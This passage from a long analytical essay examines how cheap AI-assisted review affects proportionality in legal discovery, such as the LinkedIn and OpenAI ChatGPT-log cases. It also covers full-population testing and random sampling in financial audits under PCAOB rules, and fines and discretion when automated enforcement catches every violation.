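The order binds no other court. DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) calls it the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final decisions on responsiveness, but the plaintiffs had not challenged that use. One executive at a discovery company concluded that cheaper machine review had not entitled anyone to a bigger search. ComplexDiscovery gives a narrower and more accurate reading, that Beeler weighed these volumes on this evidence and did not hold that falling AI prices can never matter. Plaintiffs might do better if they showed that keyword searches had missed important emails and that the data was already in a system that AI could read without further processing.

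### What the limits protect besides money

Beeler also refused two requests that had less to do with the cost of review, according to ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026). The plaintiffs wanted the files of a LinkedIn lawyer who had helped negotiate contracts with other companies. Beeler thought most of the lawyer's internal messages were probably privileged, and that the plaintiffs were only guessing that the rest would fill a gap. The plaintiffs also wanted text messages from all 19 custodians' work and personal phones. They had not shown that the texts contained substantive business discussion missing from the other records, and Beeler also considered the disruption to the custodians' private lives.

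Privilege can protect information even when producing it would cost little. In May 2026, Judge Beeler refused to make the software company Workday hand over data from bias tests of its AI because Workday's lawyers had curated the data and used the results, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

Judges rarely exempt trade secrets from discovery altogether, but they can issue protective orders that limit who may see them and for what purpose. AI creates a new risk that a lawyer will leak the secrets by pasting them into an outside chatbot. Some courts have barred lawyers from putting confidential material into publicly accessible AI tools.

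The rules also discourage fishing, or using discovery to find out whether there is anything to sue about. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to state a plausible claim before discovery begins, partly because the expense of discovery could push defendants into settling weak cases. Cheap review weakens that reason, but it also makes fishing more likely to succeed. A model that read all of a large company's email could probably find a breach of some rule. The requirement therefore has a second justification that doesn't depend on cost, which is that nobody should have to open their files to an opponent who has no particular wrong in mind.

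#### Twenty million conversations

Copyright lawsuits against OpenAI tested how well discovery protects people who are not parties to a case. The New York Times and other newspapers wanted to know how ChatGPT used their articles, and the evidence was in users' conversations. The newspapers first asked for 120 million conversation logs and then accepted OpenAI's counteroffer of 20 million, according to The AI Report's *Federal Judge Orders OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. OpenAI later proposed to search that sample and hand over only the results. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026.

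LinkedIn and OpenAI both wanted to search first and produce only what the search found. The outcomes differed more because of relevance than because of the cost of review. OpenAI's defence is fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that even logs without the newspapers' content could be relevant to that defence. Such logs could presumably show, for instance, what else people use ChatGPT for. The LinkedIn plaintiffs had not shown that the files outside the keyword searches would add anything.

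Wang relied on three safeguards for ChatGPT users: a reduction in the number of logs from tens of billions to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order.

The smaller volume protects everyone outside the sample, but it protects those inside less than it once would have. At $1 each, reading 20 million conversations would cost $20 million, so lawyers would have read only a fraction. At five cents each, they can have all of them read for $1 million. A court can also increase the volume. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it added a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text.

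A court could instead base the sample size on the question it needs to answer. If one conversation in 10,000 reproduced an article, a random sample of one million would contain about 100 such conversations, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. A sample of twenty million would narrow the margin to about 4% but expose twenty times as many conversations.

In experiments, language models have identified people from their writing alone, so removing identifying details protects people less than it used to. Removing too much also makes the logs useless as evidence. The sample OpenAI delivered in December reportedly had so many redactions that the court called it unusable.

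The protective order depends least on the cost of review, because it limits what the lawyers may do with a conversation even if reading it is cheap. But it can't undo a leak, and the users had no say in its terms. Stein also gave weight to the users' having voluntarily shared their conversations with OpenAI. Five months later, in *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about location data, but that case concerned the Fourth Amendment, which restrains the government and not newspapers seeking evidence.

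### The case for wider discovery

The best example for supporters of wider discovery comes from the same litigation. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT at OpenAI, described AI products in writing as "largely substitutive" and an "existential threat" to publishers. These statements bear directly on whether ChatGPT harms the market for news, and the newspapers could hardly have obtained them without discovery.

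It is also hard for an opponent to check a party's claim that discovery would be too burdensome. OpenAI had said that it could not search its training data and that searching its ChatGPT logs would be technically onerous. In July 2026 the newspapers suing it asked the court to punish it for allegedly deleting logs and concealing its search tools for two years, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, adds that an OpenAI engineer allegedly testified about a database of some 78 million anonymised conversations, which the company had built before the Times sued. OpenAI rejects the accusations. If they are true, it had already done part of the work it described as onerous.

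Cheaper review should also help people with small claims. A worker with a $50,000 claim might need a search of 50,000 of an employer's emails. At the rates in the table, that search would cost about $52,000 with human review and $5,400 with AI, so the employer could no longer defeat the request by objecting to the expense. The worker's lawyer could also use software to read whatever the employer handed over, which might once have been too much for a small firm to review.

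Companies' lawyers reply that the savings should not justify more requests. Robey-Phillips and Solinger (2026), in *Generative AI Does Not Eliminate Discovery Burden*, write that prosecutors, too, sometimes insist that companies use AI before narrowing the files with keywords. They argue that companies adopt AI to cut the cost of discovery, not to expand it, and that collecting and storing data is still expensive and sometimes intrusive. They are right that those costs remain, as LinkedIn's terabytes show. But none of the six factors entitles the producing side to keep the savings, so more requests are proportional if the expense falls and the likely benefit does not.

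The point about intrusion is stronger, and it applies to poorer plaintiffs as well as to companies. Both sides can demand discovery, so the employer in the example can ask for the worker's texts, medical records and social media posts, which AI can also read cheaply. A worker's phone contains far more private information than a company's emails about pricing, which are mostly business records. Low reading costs are therefore a good reason to order a wider search of the emails, but not of the phone.

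## Sampling in financial audits

A public company pays its auditor's fee, depends on a favourable opinion and rarely resists opening its books. Time was the main limit on how much auditors read, so auditing standards made sampling an accepted method.

An audit opinion gives "reasonable assurance", meaning a high level of confidence but not certainty, that a company's financial statements are free of material misstatement. A misstatement is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, so a missing $200 in a company with billions in sales usually isn't material. Auditors settle for less than certainty partly because inspection costs money. But even free inspection would leave some uncertainty, because accounts contain estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, and people who commit fraud forge documents to hide it.

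Because of cost, the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, lets auditors test a sample of items and accept some uncertainty about the rest. Part of that uncertainty is sampling risk, the risk that an auditor who tests a sample will reach a different conclusion than if they had applied the same test to every item.

### Why 59 items can be enough

Suppose a share *p* of a company's invoices is wrong and an auditor picks *n* invoices at random. Each pick has a chance of 1 − *p* of being correct, so the chance that the auditor finds no errors at all is

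(1 − *p*)^*n*.

The auditor wants to rule out an error rate of 5% or more. If exactly 5% of invoices are wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* invoices contains no errors is 0.95^*n*, and at any higher rate it is smaller. The smallest sample that brings this chance below 0.05 is 59 invoices, which gives 0.0485, while 58 gives 0.0510. An auditor who tests 59 invoices and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the invoices are wrong.

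"95% confident" here means that if 5% or more of the invoices were wrong, there would be less than a one-in-twenty chance of finding no errors in a sample of 59. This is not the probability that the accounts are right, which also depends on how common errors were to begin with.

A similar calculation gives the most errors that a clean sample of any size leaves room for. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

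*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Zero errors in 300 items bounds the error rate at about 1%, and zero errors in 3,000 bounds it at about 0.1%. A plan that tolerates one error needs 93 items instead of 59 for the 5% limit.

The number of invoices a company has barely affects how many an auditor needs to test. The auditor would need to test 57 out of 1,000 and 59 out of 100 million, which is why sampling saved so much work in large audits.

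If auditors sample by invoice, a $10 invoice counts as much as a $10 million one, which doesn't help them judge materiality. They can instead give every dollar the same chance of selection and then check the invoice that contains each selected dollar. If an account totals $100 million and a $5 million error would be material, 59 randomly chosen dollars have a 95% chance of including at least one dollar of $5 million in invented sales. The chance is the same whether the invented sales are in one large invoice or thousands of small ones.

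Sampling is much worse at finding a few bad items among many. The table assumes a million invoices, ten of them forged.

| Invoices tested, with no errors found | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors that could remain | Chance of picking at least one of the ten forgeries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 50,000 | 0.06% |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 26% |

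If the ten forgeries are small, an auditor can miss them and still provide reasonable assurance. But investors would presumably want to know about them, because they could be the start of a larger fraud.

### What testing every item leaves undone

Full-population testing applies an audit test to every transaction instead of a sample, which removes sampling risk. According to the PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024), some auditors already used software to run such tests before AI agents could read documents at scale, mostly on revenue, inventory, journal entries, expected credit losses and investments. They used the software mainly to identify risks, and increasingly to test the figures.

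Checking more transactions often means checking each one less thoroughly. A person testing one sale can call the customer, but software testing a million sales typically compares one field in the company's database with another, such as the quantity invoiced with the quantity shipped. An invented sale will pass that test if a manager also enters a matching shipment. The PCAOB suggests that after such a match an auditor may still have to examine a sample of records from outside the company, such as purchase orders and cash receipts. When some commenters asked whether a clean result across a whole population could be sufficient evidence by itself, the board declined to give a general answer because circumstances vary too much.

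Missing records are even harder to detect. If a company never enters a supplier's bill, testing every recorded bill will not find it, so the auditor has to start from another source, perhaps the supplier or payments made after the end of the year.

The test itself may be badly designed. The PCAOB gives the example of home loans that a company values by the price of the houses that secure them. Sales of houses in the same area are good evidence for those values. An auditor who instead used figures that mix houses with offices, which are poor evidence, would make the same mistake on every loan, and testing more loans would not reduce it.

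People also misjudge the items the software flags, which auditors call exceptions. Thousands of small gaps between invoices and payments may come from exchange-rate changes that the contracts allow for. An auditor who accepts that explanation for all of them could overlook a few payments that an employee has skimmed.

### The rules for software-assisted tests

The PCAOB began studying these tools in 2017, proposed new rules in June 2023 and adopted them a year later. The rules cover "technology-assisted analysis", which means using software to analyse electronic information, and apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. Audits of calendar year 2026 are therefore the first full round under them. The rules don't require anyone to use software, although one investor group had asked the board to consider requiring certain tools. They also don't deal specifically with AI or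 with how a firm vets its tools.

#### Items that a tool flags

An auditor who flags items while testing the details of an account must investigate whether they, individually or together, indicate misstatements or weaknesses in the company's internal controls. If the auditor chose only particular items to test, such as all sales above a certain amount, the auditor must also consider the remaining items and test them if they could reasonably contain a material misstatement.

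Several commenters asked whether auditors could sample the flagged items or had to check all of them, and the PCAOB chose not to prescribe an answer. It allows auditors to group items with a common cause, as with the exchange-rate differences, but warns that grouping unrelated items may be inappropriate.

That choice greatly affects the amount of work. Suppose a tool reads a million invoices and flags one in a thousand, and each flag takes half an hour to resolve. Resolving all 1,000 flags would take 500 hours, compared with about 30 hours for a traditional sample of 59 invoices. Sampling 59 of the flags would also take about 30 hours, but even if that sample were clean, there could still be almost 50 real errors among the 1,000 items the auditor already had reason to doubt.

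Auditors who use software must also still examine individual items when a risk is significant. For these risks, which include fraud, PCAOB standards require a "test of details", which the auditor applies to items within an account. Comparing total revenue with a model's prediction is not enough, however sophisticated the model.

#### Whether the data is genuine

A full-population test is only as good as the file that the company supplies. Much of that file may have originated elsewhere, as bank statements, customers' orders or delivery records from a shipping firm do, but the company has held it since and could have changed it. The new rules require the auditor to take two steps before relying on such information:

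1. Find out where the information came from, how the company received, kept and processed it, and what changes the company made.
2. Either test the information for changes and evaluate their effect, or test the company's controls over receiving, keeping and processing it.

The auditor can test the information itself by comparing the company's file with what the outside party originally sent, or by getting the information directly from that party. The PCAOB gives the example of checking interest rates in a company's system against the US Treasury's own figures. Some changes are harmless, such as rewriting European dates in the American format, but changing an amount or deleting a customer is not.

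Auditors may well check only a sample of the records against outside sources. The rules don't say how many they must check, and few auditors would want to obtain a million original purchase orders. A test of every transaction can therefore depend on a sample of the evidence that the transactions are real.

#### What inspectors have objected to

PCAOB inspectors review selected audits, so their expectations affect whether firms find new methods worthwhile. CalCPA, California's professional society for accountants, reports that recent inspections found problems with how firms documented AI that looks for unusual journal entries, the individual bookkeeping records behind the accounts. Firms had not recorded how they calibrated the algorithm, what data it used or how they evaluated false positives. Inspectors treat the missing documentation as a deficiency even if the AI's results were correct.

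Asking for such records is reasonable, because without them nobody can tell whether a population is clean or the tool flagged too little. They also cost money. CalCPA reports that a PCAOB board member publicly warned that inspectors might insist that firms turn over "every rock" in the documentation of their models. AI might then be more expensive for a firm to defend than a manual sample, which an inspector can repeat with a list of items and a calculator.

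### Six discrepancies in a credit-card audit

In *From Sampling to Continuous Assurance*, published by ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure information systems, Wang and Vasudevan describe an AI-assisted test of credit-card statements. Auditors had been comparing about 0.5% of the statements with the underlying records. The new system turned every statement into structured data and compared them all with the records, and auditors judged the exceptions. The test found six confirmed discrepancies, and the recurring cost of testing fell by more than 94%.

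A random sample of 0.5% would very probably have missed all six errors. The chance of including at least one is 1 − 0.995^6, or about 3%, whatever the total number of statements. But the old method was designed to measure how common errors were, and an auditor who found none in the sample would have correctly concluded that they were rare, since six in a large set of statements is a tiny rate.

Finding the six errors is more useful if they share a cause. A fault in the program that calculates interest, for example, might affect only a few customers this month but many more after the next change in rates. If the errors are unrelated, the bank should still correct them, but investors learn very little about its accounts from them.

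This is one implementation, described by the method's designers, so it shows what full testing can do but not what it usually finds. Six is a minimum because it counts only the discrepancies that the system detected and the auditors confirmed. Estimating how many the system missed would require separately checking statements it had passed.

### Where the standard-setters stand on AI

American rules specific to AI are still at the consultation and research stage. The PCAOB asked for comments on its strategic priorities in March 2026 and received 71 letters. Clear guidance on using AI was one of the letters' five main themes, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB unveils draft strategic plan for 2026-2030, seeks public feedback*. In June, the board asked for public comment on its standard-setting agenda for the first time, Ho (2026) reports in *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities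 for the first time*. In that request, the board described data and technology, including AI, as "a critical emerging issue".

The resulting agenda is fairly cautious. The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists data and technology as a research project, which may or may not lead to new standards. A separate project on auditors' responsibility for detecting fraud may also consider new technology. Staff plan to write guidance on companies' use of "super intelligence" in preparing their accounts and auditors' use of it in checking them, but the agenda doesn't define the term. In November the board approved a plan for 2026 to 2030 that includes updating its standards to reflect current audit technology, according to *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026).

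Firms assume that the existing standards permit AI. CalCPA points out that the PCAOB has not formally confirmed this, so a firm that replaces a familiar sample with an AI test takes some regulatory risk. In June, the board announced a process for firms to ask how its standards apply.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards many other countries use, has decided against rules for particular technologies. In August 2026 it proposed revisions to three standards, on audit evidence, responses to risk and analytical procedures. *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) argues that general principles will stay relevant longer while technology changes quickly. The proposals would redefine audit evidence for a digital environment and strengthen requirements for judging whether information is relevant and reliable. Comments are due by 15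 December, and the IAASB (2026) aims to finish the standards in the last quarter of 2027.

The international board is publishing four guides on AI tools that add no new requirements. The first is available and covers what counts as an AI-enabled tool and how a firm should assess its risks, according to IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance*. Guides on vetting tools before use, overseeing them during an audit and monitoring them afterwards should follow by August 2027. IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026) reports that the guides grew out of eight roundtables in late 2025 with more than 240 participants, including auditors, regulators and investors.

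General principles don't go out of date when software changes, as rules written for specific software do. But they leave each firm to decide whether it still needs a random sample once software has tested everything.

### Whether to keep random samples

There are good arguments for giving up random samples. When software can run the same test on every invoice for a few dollars, cost no longer justifies the uncertainty of a sample. Random selection also makes experts spend most of their time on ordinary transactions. Thirty hours spent on unusual payments to a director's relatives will probably find more fraud than thirty hours spent on 59 invoices chosen at random. Sampling also adds nothing to some mechanical tests. If a program has correctly recalculated the interest on every loan, an auditor who repeats the calculation on 59 loans only confirms the program's arithmetic.

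However, exceptions are a biased selection by design, so the auditor cannot use their error rate to estimate the errors in the transactions that the software passed. A random sample of those transactions gives an unbiased estimate. The auditor must check the sample by a different and better method, such as asking the customer, because repeating the software's comparison would repeat its mistakes. In the Redgrave test of document review, an expert who read a random sample found the gaps that the human team's own quality check had missed.

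Random samples are poor at measuring very rare failures, though. If an auditor checks 300 statements that a tool has passed and finds nothing wrong, up to 1% of the passed statements could still be wrong, which is 10,000 in a million. Confirming that no more than six in a million were wrong would take about 500,000 checks. Auditors can test the tool with fewer checks by planting known errors in a copy of the data. If the tool catches all of 59 planted errors, the same arithmetic as before gives 95% confidence that its recall is above 95%, but only for errors like the planted ones, and a new kind of fraud may look quite different.

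Random selection is also hard to prepare for. Finance staff answer the auditor's questions about flagged items every year, so they can learn what triggers a flag. Someone who knows the software flags sales above $100,000 and mismatched dates can split a false sale into smaller ones and make the dates agree. They can't tailor their changes to a random sample, because nobody knows beforehand which invoices it will include. If a company doctored 1% of its invoices to pass every automated test, 300 random picks would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The auditor would still have to recognise it as false, which again means looking outside the company's own records.

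Under PCAOB standards, auditors should make some of their procedures unpredictable, but they don't have to test a random sample alongside a full-population test. Auditors drew samples mainly to save time, and companies' uncertainty about which items would be picked was largely a by-product. In Surden's terms, this uncertainty was a latent constraint on anyone thinking of falsifying the books. An audit firm that switches entirely to automated tests could remove this constraint unintentionally.

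The two sides are mostly arguing about different uses of a sample. When records are electronic and the test is mechanical, auditors have little reason to test a sample instead of every record. A small random sample that the auditor traces to banks, customers and suppliers is still worth keeping, because it checks both the tool and the data the company fed into it. The 2024 amendments describe such a sample only as something that "may be necessary". Standard-setters could reasonably require it in any audit that relies heavily on automated tests of the company's own records. At half an hour per item, tracing 59 items would add about 30 hours to the audit, and tracing 300 would add 150. Small companies would notice that expense, so the requirement should probably vary with the size of the audit and the risk of fraud.

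## Penalties and discretion when every violation is detected

Police and regulators also see only a small share of what goes on, but unlike auditors, they punish the people they catch. A fine can seem reasonable when one speeding driver in fifty pays it but be very harsh when all fifty do. Better detection can therefore make a law more severe even if nobody amends it.

### Why rarely detected offences carry large fines

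The economist Gary Becker revived the study of law enforcement in 1968, and Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, survey the theory that followed. Someone deciding whether to break a rule compares the gain with the expected fine, which is the chance of detection, *p*, multiplied by the fine, *f*. If the violation does harm *h*, the expected fine equals the harm when

*p* × *f* = *h*, or equivalently *f* = *h* / *p*.

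If a violation does $100 of harm and inspectors catch 2% of violators, the fine should be $5,000, so that violators pay $100 each on average. If AI raises detection to 100% and the fine stays the same, every violator pays 50 times the harm.

| Chance of detection | Fine that matches $100 of harm | Expected penalty if the fine stays at $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $5,000 | $100 |
| 10% | $1,000 | $500 |
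| 50% | $200 | $2,500 |
| 100% | $100 | $5,000 |

In this theory a fine can be too high, because economists also count the violator's gain. A delivery driver who saves $400 by blocking a lane, at a cost of $100 to other drivers, does more good than harm. A certain fine of $100 lets the driver go ahead and pay, but a certain fine of $5,000 does not. (This reasoning suits parking better than assault, where few people would want to count the attacker's gain.)

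Becker added that a government that can also choose *p*, the chance of being fined, should set the fine as high as it can and inspect rarely. A 1% chance of a $10,000 fine deters as well as a 2% chance of a $5,000 fine and takes fewer inspections. This argument depends on inspection being expensive, so it loses its force when inspection is cheap.

The simple formula assumes that violators know the odds, don't mind risk, can afford the fine and never face a false accusation. Polinsky and Shavell show that more realistic assumptions often favour lower fines. People who dislike risk suffer more from a small chance of a ruinous fine than from paying its average cost for certain. Very high fines for small offences also leave little room for higher fines for worse ones, so if a factory faces the maximum fine for a small spill, the fine gives it no further reason to avoid a large one. One correction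 raises the fine, because violators should also pay the cost of imposing it. If each ticket costs $20 to process, the right fine with certain detection is $120.

Polinsky and Shavell also distinguish enforcement aimed at a single offence from general enforcement, in which one inspection can reveal several kinds of offence. A police officer at the roadside, for example, may see littering, speeding and drivers running red lights. A language model that reads a company's records can also reveal several kinds of offence, so it could make the fines for many offences too high at once.

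Legislatures rarely set fines by formula, and nobody knows how much of a typical fine is meant to offset low detection. But whatever lawmakers' reasons for the amount, raising detection from 2% to 100% multiplies the expected penalty by 50.

### Certain fines compared with large ones

In Becker's simplest model, doubling the chance of a fine deters as much as doubling its size. Later research mostly finds that the chance matters more. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reached that conclusion in a 2013 review of the evidence on deterrence. One reason, which Polinsky and Shavell give for prison, is that offenders may care little about years far in the future, so a longer sentence adds less deterrence than its length suggests.

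Van Doren's *Automated Regulatory Enforcement* reviews a randomised trial in Fresno, California, by Browne, Gazze, Greenstone and Rostapshova (2023). The trial varied both the size of fines for breaking water-conservation rules and the method of enforcement, with some households monitored automatically through smart meters and others inspected in person as usual. Automated enforcement raised the share of households penalised from 0.1% to 14%. It reduced violations by 17% and water use by 3%, while higher fines had little effect. The results suggest that more certain punishment deters violations better than larger fines, though a 17% drop is modest for such a large increase in the chance of punishment. Automated enforcement also raised customer complaints to about twelve times their usual level, and the city cancelled it.

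Goncalves and Mello (2025), in *Police Discretion and Public Safety*, used 1.69 million speeding tickets from the Florida Highway Patrol to measure how larger fines affect later offences. Officers there often write down a lower speed than they observed. Nearly a third of tickets are for exactly 9 miles per hour over the limit, just below the point where the fine rises by $75. Some officers give this discount often and others never do, so they could compare drivers ticketed by lenient and strict officers in the same places and shifts. A $125 increase in the fine reduced the chance of another traffic offence within a year by 1.6 percentage points. Proportionally, a 10% larger fine reduced that chance by only about 0.7%. These estimates cover only drivers who had just been fined, and higher fines may also deter drivers who have never had a ticket.

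### Laws that assume some leniency

The argument against enforcing every law fully applies whatever the size of the fines. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, contend that lawmakers wrote many rules on the unstated assumption that police would enforce them only some of the time, and with judgment. In an earlier experiment, they found that an automated system could issue a typical driver more than 500 speeding tickets during a one-hour commute, on a route that at most two police cars watched on any given day. The total comes from a continuous stream of speed readings. The rules didn't settle whether an hour of speeding was one offence or 500, because nobody had to decide this when an officer could stop a car only once.

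Some lawmakers may rely on leniency deliberately. In *Insincere Rules*, Gilbert (2015) argues that they can get the behaviour they want by writing a stricter rule. For example, a legislature that wants people to drive at 65 mph might set the limit at 55. Van Doren describes a Maryland highway with a 55 mph limit where anyone who obeys it risks being hit from behind, and he calls strict laws with weak enforcement "optimal hypocrisy". Criminal law has similar rules. In *Prosecutorial Decriminalization*, Luna (2012) quotes the law professor Sanford Kadish, who wrote in 1962 of criminal statutes that "seem deliberately to overcriminalize" by covering conduct that did not concern the legislature. Prosecutors then decide which cases deserve a charge. A Cato Institute article argued that this discretion is as much a part of the law as any other rule, and noted that many local governments declined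 to prosecute small drug offences to save resources for larger ones.

The case for incomplete enforcement rests on three claims: that legislators did not plan for total enforcement, that officials' discretion corrects bad or overbroad rules, and that some lawbreaking shows when a law should change. The evidence for the first is fairly good, at least for traffic law. But a legislature that deliberately made a rule too strict could rewrite it to state the limit it wants, so this claim is a reason to revise the rule before automating its enforcement, not to keep enforcement weak permanently. Some legislators may resist, because broad statutes make it easier for prosecutors to win convictions.

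### How well discretion corrects bad rules

An officer can excuse a driver who is speeding to hospital, but software that only compares a speed with a limit can't. Hartzog and colleagues add that a program's designers have to decide in advance how it will treat every situation, while an officer can respond to one that nobody foresaw. Language models weaken this point, because they can read an explanation and consider circumstances that no programmer listed. But the driver still needs a way to give the explanation, and someone has to decide how far the model may reduce or waive the penalty.

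Goncalves and Mello use the Florida data to test directly how officers use their discretion. They estimate that reoffending would fall by 2.2% if every ticketed driver paid the full fine for the observed speed. About half of that gain comes from the particular drivers whom officers now spare. Officers tend to give full fines to drivers who are more likely to offend again, but those drivers respond least to a higher fine. This choice makes the roads less safe, but it fits an ordinary sense of fairness because the worst drivers pay most, and Goncalves and Mello don't claim that it is wrong overall. The study covers only discounts to drivers who received tickets, so it can't show whether officers choose well when they give only a warning.

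Discretion can also be unfair. Hartzog and colleagues cite the law professor Elizabeth Joh, who observes that police often use traffic stops as a pretext to look for other crimes, and that officers' stereotypes are especially damaging because of the power officers hold. Over thousands of stops, this alienates whole communities. Joh argues that automated traffic enforcement could remove many of the occasions for such stops. Fining every violator $50 is arguably fairer than fining $500 to the one in ten an officer chooses, even though the average penalty is the same.

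Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge these problems but still want to preserve some inefficiency. They divide law enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and propose that a government that automates one stage should keep or add human effort at another. In Modesto, California, a police officer spent a few hours each day reviewing about 40 possible red-light violations recorded by cameras and rejected about 20% of them. Most of his reasons were defects in the evidence, such as a blurred photograph or a vehicle blocking the view, but he also showed some leniency by dismissing cases that were "just real close". Washington, D.C., issued more than 580,000 automated speeding tickets in 2013, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center. At the Modesto officer's pace, reviewing them would have taken about 40 officers, each working a few hours every day of the year.

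### Lawbreaking that changes the law

Mulligan (2008), in *Perfect Enforcement Of Law*, divides complete enforcement into perfect prevention, perfect surveillance and perfect correction. The article's examples include red-light cameras and the recording industry's automated searches for illegal music files. Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, objects that Mulligan names the three forms but does not analyse them separately. The difference between preventing violations and detecting them matters a great deal for the claim that lawbreaking improves the law.

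Rich gives three examples in which a conviction led the US Supreme Court to strike down a state law. Richard and Mildred Loving had broken Virginia's ban on interracial marriage, Gregory Lee Johnson had burned a flag in Texas, and John Lawrence and Tyron Garner had broken Texas's ban on gay sex. All of them had been caught, so perfect detection would not have stopped their challenges, but prevention would have, because no one can be convicted of breaking a law that is impossible to break. Rich's main example of prevention is a car that will not start if its driver is drunk.

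Perfect detection also threatens legal change, though more slowly, because somebody has to try living differently before others can judge whether the rule against it makes sense. Many people broke the bans on interracial marriage and gay sex without being caught, and their ordinary lives gave neighbours a reason to doubt the laws. If the police had arrested all of them, others would have been afraid to follow. *The right to break the law?* (Custers, 2023) compares such lawbreaking to the small genetic variations that let a species adapt.

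The comparison doesn't show how much lawbreaking a society needs, or of which kinds. A legal system, unlike evolution, has to consider victims' rights, and most burglars aren't breaking the law to test a better one. A Stanford CIS (2010) post asks whether people who could "switch off murder" would really decline to do so. The case for tolerance is strongest where an offence has no clear victim and people disagree about whether it should be an offence. Fallon's *Imperfect Protection Against Perfect Enforcement* argues that the Fourth Amendment should protect some lawbreaking directly, because the drug-dog cases leave no constitutional limit on technology that reveals only illegal conduct. Courts would then have to decide which crimes are socially useful, which elected legislatures are better placed to do.

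Supporters of full enforcement expect it to get bad laws repealed faster. Drug laws, for example, may have survived because police mostly enforced them against people with little political influence. If lawmakers' children faced the same risk of arrest, the laws might not last. *Imagining Perfect Surveillance* explores this idea through a fictional speech from 2031 about a machine that reports almost every crime. In the story, the publicity shames offenders so much that they can't campaign effectively for repeal, and wealthy offenders seek mercy for themselves instead of a change in the law. Crime then falls, which makes it practical to punish the remaining offenders, and most of the old penalties survive. The story describes a plausible way for the theory to fail, though it isn't evidence that the theory is wrong.

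Detection records might also help lawmakers find bad rules. Sutherland, a columnist for the Spectator, suggests that if a traffic camera catches one person a day, the problem is probably the driver, but if it catches 100, the problem is probably the sign or the speed limit. He adds that the cameras that catch the most people also make the most money, so the operator has little reason to report the problem.

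### What happened with traffic cameras

Speed cameras change how people drive. *Speeding into the Future* reports a 2016 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that compared roads with cameras in Montgomery County, Maryland, with similar roads in Virginia. The study found that drivers on the camera roads were 62% less likely to exceed the limit by more than 10 miles per hour. It also estimated that a crash on those roads was 19% less likely to kill or seriously injure someone.

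The cameras also led to far more punishment. Washington's police officers wrote about 80,000 speeding tickets in 2013, and the cameras issued more than seven times as many. Philadelphia collected $17 million in red-light camera fines in the same year, according to Hartzog and colleagues. That money may improve safety if it pays for better roads, but it also gives a city a reason to keep a badly designed junction as it is.

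A camera applies the same threshold to every car, but the burden of fines can still be unequal. *Automated Stategraft* (Gipson Rankin, Moses and Powers, 2024) argues, using Chicago as an example, that cities have used camera fines to fill budget gaps at the expense of Black communities. The news organisation ProPublica found that households in Chicago's majority-Black and majority-Hispanic postcodes received camera tickets at about twice the rate of those in white areas between 2015 and 2019. No officer chose the cars, so officers' prejudice can't explain that gap, but the positions of the cameras and the design of the streets may explain part of it. A fixed fine is also a larger burden for a poor household than for a rich one.

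Voters have mostly rejected red-light and speed cameras. *Speeding into the Future* counts 43 local elections with a referendum on them, and the cameras lost 39. These votes are some evidence on whether full enforcement leads to repeal. People objected once enforcement became strict, but they voted out the cameras and left the traffic laws in place. Fresno also cancelled its automated enforcement. A backlash may therefore bring back the old combination of a strict rule and weak enforcement, along with its unfairness. Groups too small or unpopular to win a vote may remain subject to full enforcement.

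One response is to use cameras selectively. Askland (2015) draws on Arizona's experience with statewide speed cameras to argue that the harm to privacy outweighs the benefits of widespread use, though not necessarily of targeted use. New York has tried targeted use with small fines. AI cameras on its buses record vehicles that block bus lanes and stops, and fines start at $50 and rise to $250 for repeat offences within a year. The city's transit agency, which runs the programme, reports that buses on routes with cameras run about 5% faster on average and that collisions have fallen by about 20%, though other changes to the same streets may account for some of the improvement. The fines are close to the level the deterrence formula gives when detection is likely, because a first offence costs little and only persistent offenders pay much.

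### Copyright notices written by software

Copyright enforcement became automated much earlier. US courts can award $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, without proof of the actual loss. If an illegal copy of a song costs its owner one $1 sale, awards of $750 match the total harm only when the owner catches about one infringer in 750. People who share a song with thousands of others do more harm, but the same minimum applies to someone who made a single copy.

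Copyright owners ask for removal more often than for damages. Since 1998, American law has protected websites from liability for users' infringement if they promptly take material down after a valid complaint. The procedure suited an owner who had found a particular copy and took the time to write a complaint. Companies now use software to search for copies and send complaints in bulk, and some websites use software to process those complaints.

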